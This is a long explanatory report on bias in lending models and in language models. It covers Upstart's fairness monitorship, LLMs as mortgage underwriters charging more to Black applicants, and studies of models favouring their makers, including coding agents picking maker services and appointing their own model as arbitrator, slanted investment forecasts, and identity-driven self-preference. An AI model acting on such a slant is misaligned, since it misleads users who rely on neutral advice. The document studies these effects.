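Since 2014 Upstart, an American lending platform, has used machine learning and unconventional data, including applicants' education, partly to approve people with short credit histories. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, gave Upstart a letter that meant the agency would not take action over its model. Kumar and colleagues report that advocacy groups later complained that the agency had not tried to replicate Upstart's fairness analysis. In 2020 one such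 group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that applicants from colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but it made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an independent monitor test its model.

The monitor, a law firm working with statisticians, published four reports. The last, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no good evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, meaning that its predictive power came solely or largely from its link with the trait. But the model approved Black applicants at less than 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants, which was the monitor's threshold for a gap large enough to matter. Differences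 in interest rates were below its threshold.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes proxy tests that the monitor considered more rigorous than many that some lenders routinely use. The monitor first trained separate models to guess a trait from all of Upstart's variables together, and scored the guesses from 0 to 1, counting both false alarms and missed cases. For sex, the variables raised the score from 0.65 to 0.75, which the monitor judged too small a gain to matter, though one could disagree. For being 62 or older, they raised it from 0.06 to 0.56. The monitor then retrained Upstart's model on younger borrowers only and on older borrowers only. The variables that revealed age, such as graduation year, still improved predictions within each group, so they did more than separate old from young.

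Two facts limit what the clean result on proxies shows about unchosen data. The monitor couldn't check the combinations of variables the model forms internally, which might track race even if no single input does. Upstart had also changed the model before testing began. It had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where one racial minority makes up at least 80 per cent of students were equal, on average, to the rest. The monitor therefore tested a model that Upstart had already corrected with race in mind.

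Relman Colfax deliberately compared approval rates without adjusting for applicants' creditworthiness, whereas Bartlett and colleagues compared borrowers of equal risk. Both choices make sense. Adjusting for risk is necessary to find out whether a lender treats borrowers of equal risk differently. But if the lender's own measure of risk may be the source of the gap, adjusting for it hides both the gap and the possibility that another measure would work as well and exclude fewer people.

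The monitor searched for such a measure and found two candidates worth discussing. The table compares them with the model that Upstart was using.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of Upstart's lending partners | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

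Relman Colfax, the monitor, thought Model 2 would probably have been good enough, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended a general method instead of a particular model. Upstart refused to adopt the part of the method for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough, and the two sides never agreed.

Upstart wanted to compare the two models' errors on the same borrowers. Chance variation that affects both models then cancels out, so the comparison can detect even a small loss of accuracy. Relman Colfax, the monitor, instead estimated how much the existing model's average error could vary by chance, and accepted any alternative whose error fell within that range. Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. But a real difference can be too small to matter in practice, and the monitor had some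 evidence that this one was. In a separate experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the standard one on loans from the years used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. However, the monitor had used some later data to choose which variables to drop, which may have made the fairer model look better than it was.

The monitor's range also has a weakness. It was 10 points by one calculation and about 5 by another that split the data more often, so how much accuracy a lender should be willing to give up would depend partly on how it ran its tests. Model 2 passes either way. Lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to match the existing one exactly on the measure the existing one was built to do well on. Upstart said the monitor's alternative would have reduced accuracy unacceptably. The company offered its own alternative, which the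 monitor did not validate.

The profit figures are somewhat suspect because they were calculated as if the existing model were right about every borrower, which makes almost any other model look worse. Upstart's model predicts both defaults and early repayment. A default hurts everyone involved, but early repayment mostly hurts investors, who lose interest payments. When the monitor looked only at defaults, Model 2 predicted them as well as the existing model. So the disputed accuracy seems to have mattered mainly to investors, and the target seems to reflect their interests. Upstart depends on their money, although it would have earned more in fees from the additional loans.

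### Language models as underwriters

None of these lenders used a model trained on the internet, which is the kind of model the SEC's exemption was meant for. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave language models the job of a loan officer. They tested five freely downloadable models from mid-2024 on 197 invented mortgage applicants with realistic incomes, debts and credit scores. Each model recommended an interest rate for every applicant twice, with only one detail changed. That detail was the applicant's race in one experiment and the applicant's college in another, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1 per cent of students are Black.

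The table shows how many basis points more the models charged, on average, when an applicant was Black or had gone to Howard.

| Model | Race stated | College stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 |

Cook and Kazinnik cite a study of real mortgages that found a racial gap of 13.1 basis points, or 6.5 after adjusting for applicants' finances. They write that three models produced gaps above 13.1 basis points when only the college differed, but in their results only one did. Three produced gaps above 6.5 basis points, which is the fairer comparison because the invented applicants had identical finances.

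Brigham Young is a Mormon university in Utah and Howard is in Washington, so a model could be reacting to religion, region or reputation rather than race. But Cook and Kazinnik also looked inside the models and found that the college name activated the same layers as an explicit mention of race, which makes race the more likely explanation. Nobody had chosen the training texts to make loans more expensive for Howard graduates, and Cook and Kazinnik could not establish whether the models had absorbed prejudice from those texts or a statistical association between race and credit.

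Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model set rates by itself, and that their experiment is closer to a worst case. The models they tested are also more than two years old, and better ones may behave differently. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment with real loan applications and also found that language models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. Cook and Kazinnik suspect that such instructions hide a bias without removing it, though applicants may still benefit from the changed decisions.

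Replacing the applicant's race with a college name reduced the average gap in all five models, by more than 90 per cent in Mistral but by only a fifth in the smaller Llama. Even the direction of the gap could depend on what other information the model was given. When Command R was given only an applicant's credit score and race, its interest rate was 97 basis points lower for Black applicants than for white ones. When it was given their full finances, the rate was 23 basis points higher for Black applicants. A lender would have had to run the model and compare the results to find any of these figures, because it could not have worked them out from the fact that it had deleted race or from the history of the training data.

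## Whether language models favour the companies that make them

When Cook and Kazinnik changed an applicant's college from Brigham Young to Howard, the language models charged more for the loan. Other researchers have run similar experiments with company names to test whether models favour the firms that make them. Most of these studies found that some models do, at least in some tasks. The effects range from barely measurable to very large, and the studies often differ on which makers' models show them.

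### Favouritism and deserved praise

When ChatGPT recommends an OpenAI product, the recommendation may be correct. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke fourteen older models into promoting their makers, and had language models judge whether each answer did so. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 64 per cent for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was among the strongest models of its day and Mistral 7B was a small one, so honest answers would also have praised GPT-4 more often. The paper's summary states that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but these figures can't show that. The judges may not have been neutral, since Gemini judged Gemini's answers more leniently than the other two judges did.

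In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for various purposes. To account for quality, they compared the rankings with the products' results on performance benchmarks. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high, and OpenAI's models favoured their maker the most. Benchmarks miss some merits, such as reliability in daily use, but this can't easily explain why all three companies' models overrated their own makers' products.

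Another way to allow for quality is to ask other companies' models. Suppose a model scores its maker's product 8 out of 10 and rival products 6 on average, while other companies' models give the same products 7.5 and 6. The product then seems to deserve a lead of 1.5 points, and only the remaining half point counts as favouritism:

favouritism = (own model's score for its maker − own model's score for rivals) − (other models' score for that maker − other models' score for rivals)

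This also removes the effect of popularity, if popularity influences all the models equally. Popularity is partly a merit, because a widely used service has more tutorials and people who can help. But a model may also recommend a brand merely because its name was common in the training texts. According to *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), established brands get more visibility in models' recommendations than equally good newer brands. If every model overrates Google for this reason, the resulting slant towards Google has nothing to do with who made the models.

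Comparing models with one another can't detect a slant that all of them share. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly rank AI first when users ask what to study or where to invest. Every AI company gains from that advice, so no company's model can serve as a neutral baseline.

### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

The methods of lending research also work well for testing whether a model favours a company. A researcher can change the company's name and keep everything else the same, and can expect that deleting an obvious variable won't always remove its effect. In other ways, a slant towards a firm differs from a racial gap in lending.

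A slant towards the firm should be easier to measure than a racial gap, at least for the firm itself. A broker knows what it earns from each fund, so it could calculate how much extra it earns from a slant. US lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race, except for mortgages.

Lenders and chatbot makers also have different incentives to correct bias. A lender that turns away reliable Black borrowers loses their business, so it has some reason to correct the mistake, although it may still profit from overcharging people who don't compare offers. A firm usually earns more when its chatbot overrates the firm's products, so if it judges the chatbot by sales, it will see the slant as a success.

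Lenders can eventually check their predictions by seeing which borrowers default. Nobody can check a forecast about the AI industry for years, and even then a single outcome is little help in judging whether 30 per cent was a better estimate than 35.

A lender can delete race from its data and then look for proxies, but a chatbot that discusses companies has to know their names. It often also knows which company made it, so it needs no proxy to favour its maker. Most studies of the question name the company openly, which makes them more like Cook and Kazinnik's experiment with stated race than the research on postcodes and shopping habits. They therefore provide little evidence on whether a firm's interest can enter through correlated variables.

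Finally, a lender's program usually serves the lender, whereas a chatbot's maker and deployer may have different interests. A brokerage gains nothing if its licensed chatbot praises the company that trained it, but it can write its own interest into the chatbot's instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments in which such instructions made models recommend sponsored products. A user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect in all twelve models, except where the sponsored product was harmful.

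### Choosing a supplier

Programmers increasingly use language models to write code, which often relies on outside services to store files, translate text or recognise speech. Several makers of language models, or their close partners, also sell such services. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) chose twenty kinds of task for which several providers offer comparable services, and had each of thirteen models write 1,200 pieces of code. Ten of the models came from makers with a stake in one of the providers. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls.

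The table shows how much more often each model used its maker's services than the controls did on average, in percentage points. For the last column, each model worked as an agent, using tools to build a set of ten files. Catal and colleagues counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because of the two companies' partnership.

| Model | Maker | Single pieces of code | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
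| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |

For single pieces of code, six models used their maker's services significantly more often than the controls did, and two used them significantly less often. One of those two was made by Google and the other by Amazon, and each company also made a model that favoured its services. A company-wide policy, or training text shared by all of a company's models, would presumably have pushed both models in the same direction.

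The controls also varied widely in how often they used Google's services. xAI's model used them in 18.9 per cent of its code and Mistral's model in 33.7 per cent. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used them in 44.7 per cent and IBM's larger Granite model in 41.7 per cent, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 47.0 per cent. Amazon and IBM compete with Google, so favouritism can't explain their models' high rates. The largest effect in the third column is therefore weaker evidence of favouritism than it appears.

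The results for agents are stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71.4 per cent of the files that corresponded to the single pieces of code, and no other company's model did so in more than 41.8 per cent. Nova Pro used Amazon's services in 53.1 per cent, against at most 28.4 per cent for any other company's model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, Google's share in four later files with unrelated tasks was 90.3 per cent. Consistency alone isn't a sign of favouritism, because programmers also often stay with one supplier to avoid managing several accounts, but it makes the first choice matter more.

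Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, show that much of a model's preference for a company's services can have nothing to do with who made the model. They collected about 590,000 usable answers to coding requests from seven models by six companies, and found that the models mostly preferred services from Google and Amazon. For speech recognition, DeepSeek's model used Google's services in 98.6 per cent of its answers. One of the researchers had become interested in the subject when Gemini, asked to debug a program, replaced the program's free speech recognition service with a paid one from Google. A model from almost any company might have preferred the same service, although Gemini's choice looks like an attempt to sell its maker's product.

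When a coding agent writes a program that needs a language model, its maker's main product is one of the options. *The Quiet Bundling* reports experiments with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which each agent received 25 unfinished programs of this kind and could choose whose model to use. Claude Code chose Anthropic's more than 80 per cent of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the instructions used invented figures to describe the rival's product as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88 per cent of runs.

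The researchers repeated the experiment with the same Claude model but without the wrapper, the software that supplies Claude Code's standing instructions and tools. The bare model chose Anthropic 22 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent when the instructions praised OpenAI's product. On most runs it chose OpenAI. The wrapper includes a list of optional skills, one of which covers Anthropic's programming interface. The list only describes when to use that skill, but in one run the model's written reasoning included it as a reason to choose Anthropic.

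In a related experiment, the agents had to appoint a model to a position of authority, such as arbitrating a contract or certifying an election. When the request listed no candidates, both agents nearly always appointed their own company's model. Claude Code still did so 92 per cent of the time when the request recommended a competitor, compared with 7 per cent for the bare model. A developer who uses Claude Code probably already has an account with Anthropic, which makes its choice of programming library fairly sensible but is a much weaker reason for appointing Claude as an arbitrator.

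### Judging and advising

An agent that nearly always chooses its maker's product can still review code without meaningful favouritism, as the same two agents did in *The Quiet Bundling*. They graded 25 pieces of code under randomly assigned labels that credited Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Claude Code gave about the same grades to code labelled as Claude's and as Codex's, and higher grades to code labelled as human. Codex graded code labelled as its own slightly higher than code labelled as Claude's, but it also graded code labelled as human higher.

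*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result when agents picked the best of four answers. One model had written all four, but a file credited them at random to four different models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 per cent of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26 per cent, while Codex treated the two labels equally. On general requests, each agent preferred its own company's label. Having to pick a winner may reveal a small preference that separate grades don't show. When the instructions asked for only the data suitable for a fair assessment, the effect of the labels disappeared in Claude Code but not in Codex.

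A model may also prefer its own writing even when it is not told who wrote it, and this seems to be largely because of style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75.2 per cent of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Claude's code more than 63 per cent of the time. After the researchers removed surface features such as explanatory comments, no model significantly preferred its own code. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the self-preference in earlier studies disappears after adjusting for how good the judging model is.

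Betley and colleagues also ran a test closer to the advice a broker's customers would ask for. A user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, which would make sense only if the "AI bubble" didn't pop soon, and asked how likely it was to pop within five years. The company's name shouldn't affect the answer. Three Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.5 for Opus 4.7 and 3.2 for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 didn't favour OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly disfavoured Google, giving a probability about 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

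A critic who reanalysed the published data for Opus 4.8 objected that the researchers had used only three wordings of the question, and that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was about five times as large with one wording as with another. With a thousand answers for each company and wording, the result was very precise for those three wordings. But if they are treated as a sample of all the ways to ask the question, the t statistic is −2.29, and with three wordings it would have to be beyond ±4.30 to be significant. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Twenty wordings with fifty answers each would have needed only a third as many answers and supported a more general conclusion.

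The critic also compared Claude with the other companies' models. Gemini, too, gave its lowest probability when the investment was in Anthropic, and its answers showed most of the shift for Anthropic that Claude's did. Claude's estimates were about as low for Google as for Anthropic. Google has invested in Anthropic, so Gemini isn't a fully neutral comparison, but that would be an odd reason for Gemini to favour Anthropic over Google. It seems more likely that something about Anthropic makes models in general give more optimistic answers when a user mentions it.

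In reply, the researchers conceded that three wordings were not much better than one, and that twenty would have made more sense. They also accepted that models often treat the question as partly about the named company. In their analysis of the models' written reasoning, this interpretation explained all of Gemini's lean against Google but not all of Claude's lean towards Anthropic. They pointed out that Claude also favoured Anthropic in two tasks where the company's name was more clearly irrelevant.

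In one of these, the user quoted a social media post that was sceptical of language models, and asked how likely it was that such models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, whichever company built them. Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 behaved similarly. The effect was much smaller for Opus 4.6 and came almost entirely from one wording. The GPT models again showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini's estimate was 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google.

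In the other task, an engineer was considering whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. According to one well-known paper, employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason not to fear the duller one. Claude Fable 5 mentioned this paper in 50 per cent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the engineer would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when Anthropic had made the offer.

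These results make it more likely that Claude models favour Anthropic, but they don't fully answer the objection about Gemini. Answering it would also require knowing whether other companies' models encourage engineers to join Anthropic. The researchers first tried most of their tasks on Claude and chose them partly because they produced such effects, so the results may exaggerate how much Claude differs from other models. They describe the bias towards a model's own company as small.

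In a preregistered study, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked three models from each company to discuss them, using 25 different prompts. Each company's models discussed stories about their own maker and about the other six, so the analysis could account for how serious each story was and for each model's general tone. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own makers' controversies more favourably than expected from how they described other companies', and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

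The effect for xAI was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means a model is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. Hardly any usable model could come near 1, so 0.15 is a larger effect than it seems. The result for Alibaba is less informative because the search found only two suitable stories about the company, and the researchers had to add ten by hand.

The studies don't agree on which companies' models favour their maker most. OpenAI's models promoted OpenAI the most in Dubash and Friedler's audit and also favoured it in Finke and Casper's study, but not when Betley and colleagues asked about the AI bubble. Google's models ranked Google's products too high but leaned slightly against Google as an investment. The studies used different models and methods, so their results may all be correct. But a firm can't infer from one test that a model treats its maker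 fairly in other tasks.

### Telling a model who it is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found something similar partly by accident. They gave models a list of positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all strongly associated their own names with the positive words. But the preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

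They suspected that the model no longer had information about which model it was. On its website, OpenAI apparently begins its hidden instructions by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, but a model used through the programming interface gets no such message. So they added a sentence telling GPT-4o which model it was, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The table shows how often its answers favoured GPT over a rival, where 50 per cent would be neutral.

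| What GPT-4o was working with | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's website | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| Programming interface, no stated identity | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| A sentence saying that it was ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| A sentence saying that it was the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference also extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 97.9 per cent of the time when it was told its true identity, and 10 per cent when it was told that it was a Google model. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar but less complete pattern. When the researchers told the models that they were Kingo, an invented model from an invented company called Ramp AI, the models favoured both.

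The percentages exaggerate the strength of the preference because the models had to choose a name each time, so a slight preference could decide nearly every answer. The effects were smaller in more realistic tasks. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o rated the safety of a Gemini-based hospital chatbot at 4.6 when it identified as ChatGPT and 5.1 when it identified as Gemini. Across twelve variants of such tasks, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their stated identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

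A model told it is Gemini might only be playing a part. Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which barely changed the results. They take this as evidence against role-playing, but a model told to be unbiased may still stay in character. Whether the model is role-playing makes little difference to a hospital choosing a chatbot.

### Four possible causes

A model could favour its maker because the maker's name or products are common in its training data, because of later training or written instructions, or because it identifies with the company. Few of the studies were designed to separate these causes, but some of the results do separate them.

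Frequency in the training data best explains the preferences that different makers' models share, such as the preference for Google's speech recognition. It may also explain why the bare Claude model usually chose OpenAI's programming library, if that library is more common in public code. It can't explain why a single sentence changed whether GPT-4o favoured Google or OpenAI, let alone why GPT-4o favoured an invented company. Frequency could still produce favouritism if each maker's training data contained unusually many of its own documents. But someone would have chosen to add those documents, so this would not be a case of bias from unchosen data.

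The wrapper experiment is good evidence that written instructions matter, because the underlying model stayed the same. It doesn't show which part of the wrapper had the effect, since the wrapper both identifies the model as Claude and describes Anthropic's tools. Some instructions openly serve a company or its owner. Finke and Casper cite xAI's head of engineering, who admitted that someone had changed the instructions for Grok, the company's chatbot, to exclude sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

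Instructions can also reduce a bias. In another of Betley and colleagues' tasks, Claude models shifted numerical estimates so that a user would donate to a good cause. The instructions that Anthropic uses on its website cut this bias by more than half in two of the models. Testing a model without such instructions can therefore overstate or understate its bias. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found that when users ask for shopping advice, ChatGPT's website and its programming interface share on average only 12 per cent of their source websites.

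Instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude models favoured Anthropic in the question about the AI bubble without being instructed to. They may have learned who made them during later training. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which discusses the company's mission and describes Claude as central to its commercial success. It also tells Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. Betley and colleagues suggest that Claude may have absorbed a general sympathy for Anthropic despite that rule. They contrast the constitution with OpenAI's equivalent, which expressly rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself. That difference would fit their own results for the GPT models, but Finke and Casper found that OpenAI's models also favour their maker. A more direct test would compare the same model before and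 after the later training, as Ceron and colleagues did for political views.

Similar questions arise about countries. *Do language models favor their home countries?* reports that DeepSeek's model rated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, more favourably than three Western models did, though on average no higher than it rated other leaders. It rated him higher in Chinese than in English, which suggests that the texts in each language influenced it. Its written reasoning also mentioned avoiding sensitive topics, which suggests that somebody had imposed rules on it. Both the texts and the rules seem to have affected the model.

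The identity experiments are the clearest evidence for any single cause, because Lehr and colleagues changed only what the model was told about itself. But they don't rule out a contribution from data that nobody chose for bias. People and companies generally speak well of themselves, so a model trained on their texts could learn that whoever is speaking deserves praise. The models in these experiments associated words such as "me" with positive words even when nobody had given them a name. Later training could also have produced this association, and the experiments can't separate its effect from that of the original texts.

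None of these studies refutes the assumption behind the SEC's exemption, because the models they tested weren't trained only on unchosen data. The makers wrote some of the training material and chose much of the rest. A model that favours Anthropic or Google also doesn't necessarily favour the brokerage that licenses it. But the brokerage will probably tell its chatbot whom it works for. If models tend to favour whichever company they identify with, telling the chatbot this could create a slant towards the brokerage that neither the training data nor the original model contained. Lehr and colleagues tested invented AI companies, not brokerages, so this remains a conjecture.

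## Whether good faith is enough

A brokerage that licenses a chatbot, tells it whom it works for and never wonders about slant has done nothing dishonest, but it may still have to check. Whether it must depends on the law and on what the firm owes its customers. That is separate from whether the chatbot is slanted, which depends on its outputs, and from whether anyone is to blame, which depends on what people knew and intended. The inference in step 4, that nobody has to check because nobody is to blame, therefore doesn't follow.

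The hospital program that ranked patients by cost shows that good faith isn't enough. Obermeyer and colleagues accused nobody of bad faith, yet the company that made the program helped design a better target. It would have had no reason to do so if good faith were enough to prevent a biased objective.

American discrimination law has dealt with the same problem for more than fifty years, and in 2026 the federal government changed its approach to it in lending.

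### Intent and effect

A lender commits disparate treatment if it treats an applicant worse because of a protected attribute, openly or under a pretext. Disparate impact requires no such motive. The Supreme Court first accepted this theory in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where an employer's diploma and test requirements kept out Black workers although nothing showed that they measured ability to do the job. In lending, regulators called this the effects test. It began with evidence that a practice disadvantaged a protected group more than others. The lender could answer that the practice met a legitimate business need, but it still lost if another practice would have met that need about as well with a smaller disparity. The monitor at Upstart was looking for such a practice, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

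A lender can't escape liability under either theory by deliberately using a neutral variable as a proxy for a protected trait. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), gives the example of an employer that targets workers with a certain pension status because they are likely to be old. The theories differ on cases where a program finds the proxy without anyone choosing it.

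| What happened | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| The lender chose postcode because it tracks race | Liable | Liable |
| The program relied on postcode as a proxy and the lender never looked | Not liable | Depends on business need and alternatives |
| The lender found the link and kept postcode because it predicts default | Disputable | Depends on business need and alternatives |
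| A more flexible model widened a gap without any proxy | Not liable | Depends on business need and alternatives |

When the Supreme Court upheld the Massachusetts preference for veterans, it held that knowing a rule will exclude women is different from adopting it for that purpose. By that reasoning, the lender in the third case, who tested the postcode and kept it, is safe. But the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a disparity can sometimes suggest intent, so the test results, which a lender that never tested would not have, might help a plaintiff to prove it.

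Most unintended proxies belong in the second row. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the advocacy group Free Press points out that most models are not designed to discriminate, and therefore considers disparate impact a key doctrine for AI. If liability depends only on intent, a lender whose program learned a proxy without the lender noticing has a complete defence.

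### The 2026 lending rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex and several other attributes. From 1977, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, stated that Congress had intended the effects test to apply, under which a practice can be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reversed this position on April 22, 2026. Its rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the act does not authorise the test. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected attribute. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on July 21.

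The CFPB's argument is mainly about wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the people acting, and when this fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act met this test because it forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The laws on employment and age discrimination have a similar catch-all phrase, "otherwise adversely affect". The credit act has no such phrase and forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant". The Office of Legal Counsel, which reached the same conclusion as the CFPB in June, argues that nobody can discriminate on the basis of a trait without being aware of it.

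Critics reply that the credit act does contain language about effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance, in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), notes that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* when it described barriers that discriminate in operation, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. A 1976 Senate report said courts were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. Other critics pointed out to the CFPB that the act bases punitive damages partly on how intentional a violation was, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB answered that intent comes in degrees, and that a committee report can't add something to a statute that isn't in its text.

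The Fair Housing Act poses the hardest problem for the CFPB. Its section on home loans has no catch-all phrase and closely resembles the credit act, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the section covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the section also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted. That distinction is respectable, but it rests on reasons the Court gave only briefly, and the CFPB itself complains that the Court did not meaningfully analyze the section's wording. The textual case for the new rule is therefore serious but not conclusive. In 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel informally advised that the old reading was reasonable. It now explains that courts then deferred to any reasonable agency reading, whereas since 2024 they have looked for the single best one.

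The dispute over the statute is about what Congress prohibited. The CFPB wrote that if neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability, that is "a choice of Congress". It did not find that such policies are rare or harmless, so the rule is not evidence that a lender's program is fair.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Judge Beryl Howell scheduled written arguments through January 12, 2027. The losing side will probably appeal, according to the blog, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in federal court in that state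 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders are subject to the rule unless a court sets it aside.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit act against car dealers among others, followed in August. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the agency said it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims in any context and would no longer argue that discrimination can be an unfair business practice under its general consumer-protection law. The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment cases under the credit act. It also agreed to relax some obligations in earlier settlements based on statistical evidence of disparate impact.

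### What remains, and who has to test

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans that are secured on a home or pay for improving one. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on these claims, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing them doesn't depend on that regulation. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers must rely on state law. Every state except Mississippi has some statute against credit discrimination, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers. Not all of these statutes cover unintended effects, but New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law might.

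Borrowers can also still ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading, since courts no longer have to defer to it. Enforcement may be the weaker point. The National Fair Housing Alliance says the administration has proposed ending a program that funds fair-housing nonprofits, according to Good Morning America.

Liability for discriminatory effects gives a firm a reason to test but does not require it to. Even the old Regulation B let a lender skip testing and risk a claim. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules that spell out liability for disparate impact, including from automated tools, and these also work mainly through the threat of a claim.

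Colorado goes further with a 2021 law that directs its insurance commissioner to make insurers assess whether the outside consumer data and algorithms they use discriminate unfairly. The law's definition of unfair discrimination includes unequal results that nobody intended. The first rules under the law took effect in November 2023 and require life insurers to document their testing. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it, so it may not be in force yet. Developers who examine their data can also miss a bias that comes from what the system is trained to predict.

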